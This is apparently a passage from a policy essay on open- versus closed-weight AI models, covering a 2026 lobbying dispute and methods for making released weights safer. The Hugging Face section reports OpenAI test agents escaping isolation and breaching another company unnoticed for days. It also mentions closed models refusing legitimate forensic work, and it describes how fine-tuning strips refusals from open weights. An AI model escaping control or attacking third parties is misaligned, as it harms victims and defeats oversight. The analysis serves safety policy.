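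In a real case, Blank and colleagues traced a fault in OLMo 3 7B, a tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure, to its preference data. This was harder than in the clock example because almost none of the pairs showed the fault. They found the cause because the published data also recorded which models had written the responses, and the labels would have been much less useful without that record.

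Anyone can read the preferences GPT-4.1 supplied for Olmo 3, but only OpenAI can look inside GPT-4.1 for the source of a bias. The labelers for Apertus 1.5, by contrast, are open-weight models, and the developers published the pool of responses from which they formed the pairs. Another group could rerun a labeler, examine its activations, or have a different labeler score the same pool and train a second model for comparison.

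### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter opposing such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

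The signatories acknowledge that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main safety argument is that closed models carry dangers of their own. Outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, and dependence on a few providers lets one failure affect a great many people. Open weights let many more teams look for weaknesses and build protections. Attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models that they can adapt.

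The comparison with open-source software that the signatories rely on holds better for finding faults than for fixing them. When someone finds a security hole in a program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it, because the old version leaves them exposed. When a model helps attackers, they have no reason to install a fix and can keep using the old weights for as long as they like. The comparison works much better for faults that hurt the model's own users, such as misreading clocks or being vulnerable to planted instructions.

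Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. The State of AI, a website, notes that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft rents out computing for both open and closed models. Smaller companies that build products on open models avoid paying the leading laboratories' prices. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI also signed, although both mostly sell closed models. Their signatures look less self-interested, but both companies also have open models, and neither promised to publish the weights of its best model.

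Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the letter also defends distillation. Its signatories distinguish distillation from unlawful extraction and ask for targeted rules against such extraction. This position would suit companies that want to use stronger models to label or generate training data.

Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting to protect its closed-model business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists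 and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who benefits when a model becomes dangerous. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly produce a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed, and to exempt weaker models. The tests would determine whether a particular open model is too risky.

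A supporter of open weights could accept all of this and still object that equal rules could amount to a ban on open models above a certain ability. A fair test of an open model has to include versions with the safeguards removed, since those will exist soon after release. Closed models would pass more easily because their filters stay in place. Amodei would presumably answer that this would reflect a real difference in risk. He also concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, and hopes that a shared fear of biological weapons would make that possible. Until then, mandatory tests in the United States would mostly bind American developers.

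Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and would lose customers to free ones. The other two measures in Amodei's statement, tighter limits on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation, would also hold back some of its competitors. He has argued for the chip limits for years and may well be sincere about the danger, but outsiders can't separate that concern from the commercial interest.

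In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, disputes the idea that closed providers have a useful off switch. He argues that the power to revoke access comes from a provider's contract with its customers, so it reaches only them, and the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". Most developers of leading open-weight models are also beyond the US government's reach, and two million open models are already online.

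The claim about customers is too strong, because the accounts that Anthropic banned for possible work on biological weapons belonged to its own users. Krikorian's argument works better as the weaker claim that a banned user can switch to an open model. How much a ban achieves then depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates this lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

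Restricting access to a model can give defenders a few valuable months. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could attack software without human help, it gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had brought strong abilities of this kind to anyone who downloaded it. Restricted access had given defenders a head start, as intended, but it couldn't do more while other developers kept publishing weights.

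The State of AI is almost right to describe Mozilla as having no commercial stake in the dispute, since a non-profit foundation owns it. But Mozilla also runs businesses, including one that builds open-source AI tools, and it has long competed with larger companies by promoting open alternatives. Krikorian says the dispute is largely about money, because by Mozilla's figures open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue.

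The US government did not adopt a ban. By September, Mozilla reported, Washington had debated one and declined it.

### The Hugging Face breach

Both sides of the debate over open and closed models can cite the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI test agents, which were running on OpenAI's own closed models. When Hugging Face investigated, it tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to analyze what the attackers had left behind. The models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

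For supporters of open weights, the case shows that keeping weights secret doesn't keep a model under control. OpenAI could monitor its agents, change them and switch them off. Yet according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier. The investigators also needed a tool at short notice, and the providers of the closed services decided which work was allowed.

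The best reply is that OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about the breach, and it later paused part of its training for two weeks. If an unknown group had run the same agents on downloaded weights, nobody could have switched them off centrally. The breach was also a failure of isolation during a test, and a company testing an open model could have made the same mistake.

The refusals are a weakness of closed services, but their owners can fix it. Safeguards often start out too strict. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called those on Claude Fable 5 "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would adjust them. Anthropic also gives vetted organisations access to a version with fewer restrictions on security work, but an investigator has to obtain that approval before an emergency, and smaller organisations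 may never think to apply. Keeping a capable open model ready is a sensible precaution for a security team, whichever model it normally uses.

We can't tell from this episode how often open models help attackers, because a company can describe a successful defence, but private misuse of downloaded weights may leave no record.

### Safeguards that stay with the weights

A developer who can't monitor a model could try to make its weights safer. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, where it becomes accessible again if someone removes the refusals.

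O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

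The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. A determined group could also collect the missing texts and train for longer. The method suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. A filter can remove papers on dangerous viruses and leave most of biology, but it is harder to filter out the knowledge needed to break into software, because most of it is also needed to write and repair software.

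Filters also make mistakes, and a few missed documents may be enough to teach a model what the filter was meant to keep out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that could reduce this problem. During training, the researchers directed what the model learned from documents marked as unwanted into one set of parameters, which they then deleted. This worked better than filtering when some documents were marked wrongly. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. The models were small, and the main test removed ordinary biology. In his July statement, Amodei called newer work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising for open weights, but he gave no results.

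Tamper-resistant training has a weaker record. The developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two prominent methods and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random seed, could defeat protections that had looked durable. An attacker can keep trying new settings after the developer has committed to a defence. Özcan and colleagues mention the same problem and add that these methods can weaken the model's useful abilities, but they think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

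Other developers accept that users will remove the safeguards, so they try to measure how bad the result would be. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. Compared with other open models, they were at most slightly more capable in biology. Given these results, OpenAI released gpt-oss.

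This is a better test of an open model than measuring its refusals, because it evaluates the model that a malicious user would have. It depends on the testers being at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers, and later techniques could draw more capability from the same weights. Özcan and colleagues also object that comparing a model with those already available lets the standard shift with each release. If each release were 5% more dangerous than the last and every developer considered that acceptable, the tenth such release would be 63% more dangerous than the starting point. A fixed limit would avoid this. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

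Open safety classifiers are separate models that check requests and responses, and they can give a company running an open model some of the protection of a closed service. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy the operator supplies. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI reports that the model beat a much larger general model at applying several policies at once. It also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that checking every message with gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive. A hospital or school has good reason to run such a filter, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it will leave the filter out.

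Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that Z.ai had postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for a safety assessment and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to trusted users. During such a delay, the developer can still monitor and withdraw the model, as the owner of a closed model can, and defenders can use the time to fix software. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that the released model still lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse.
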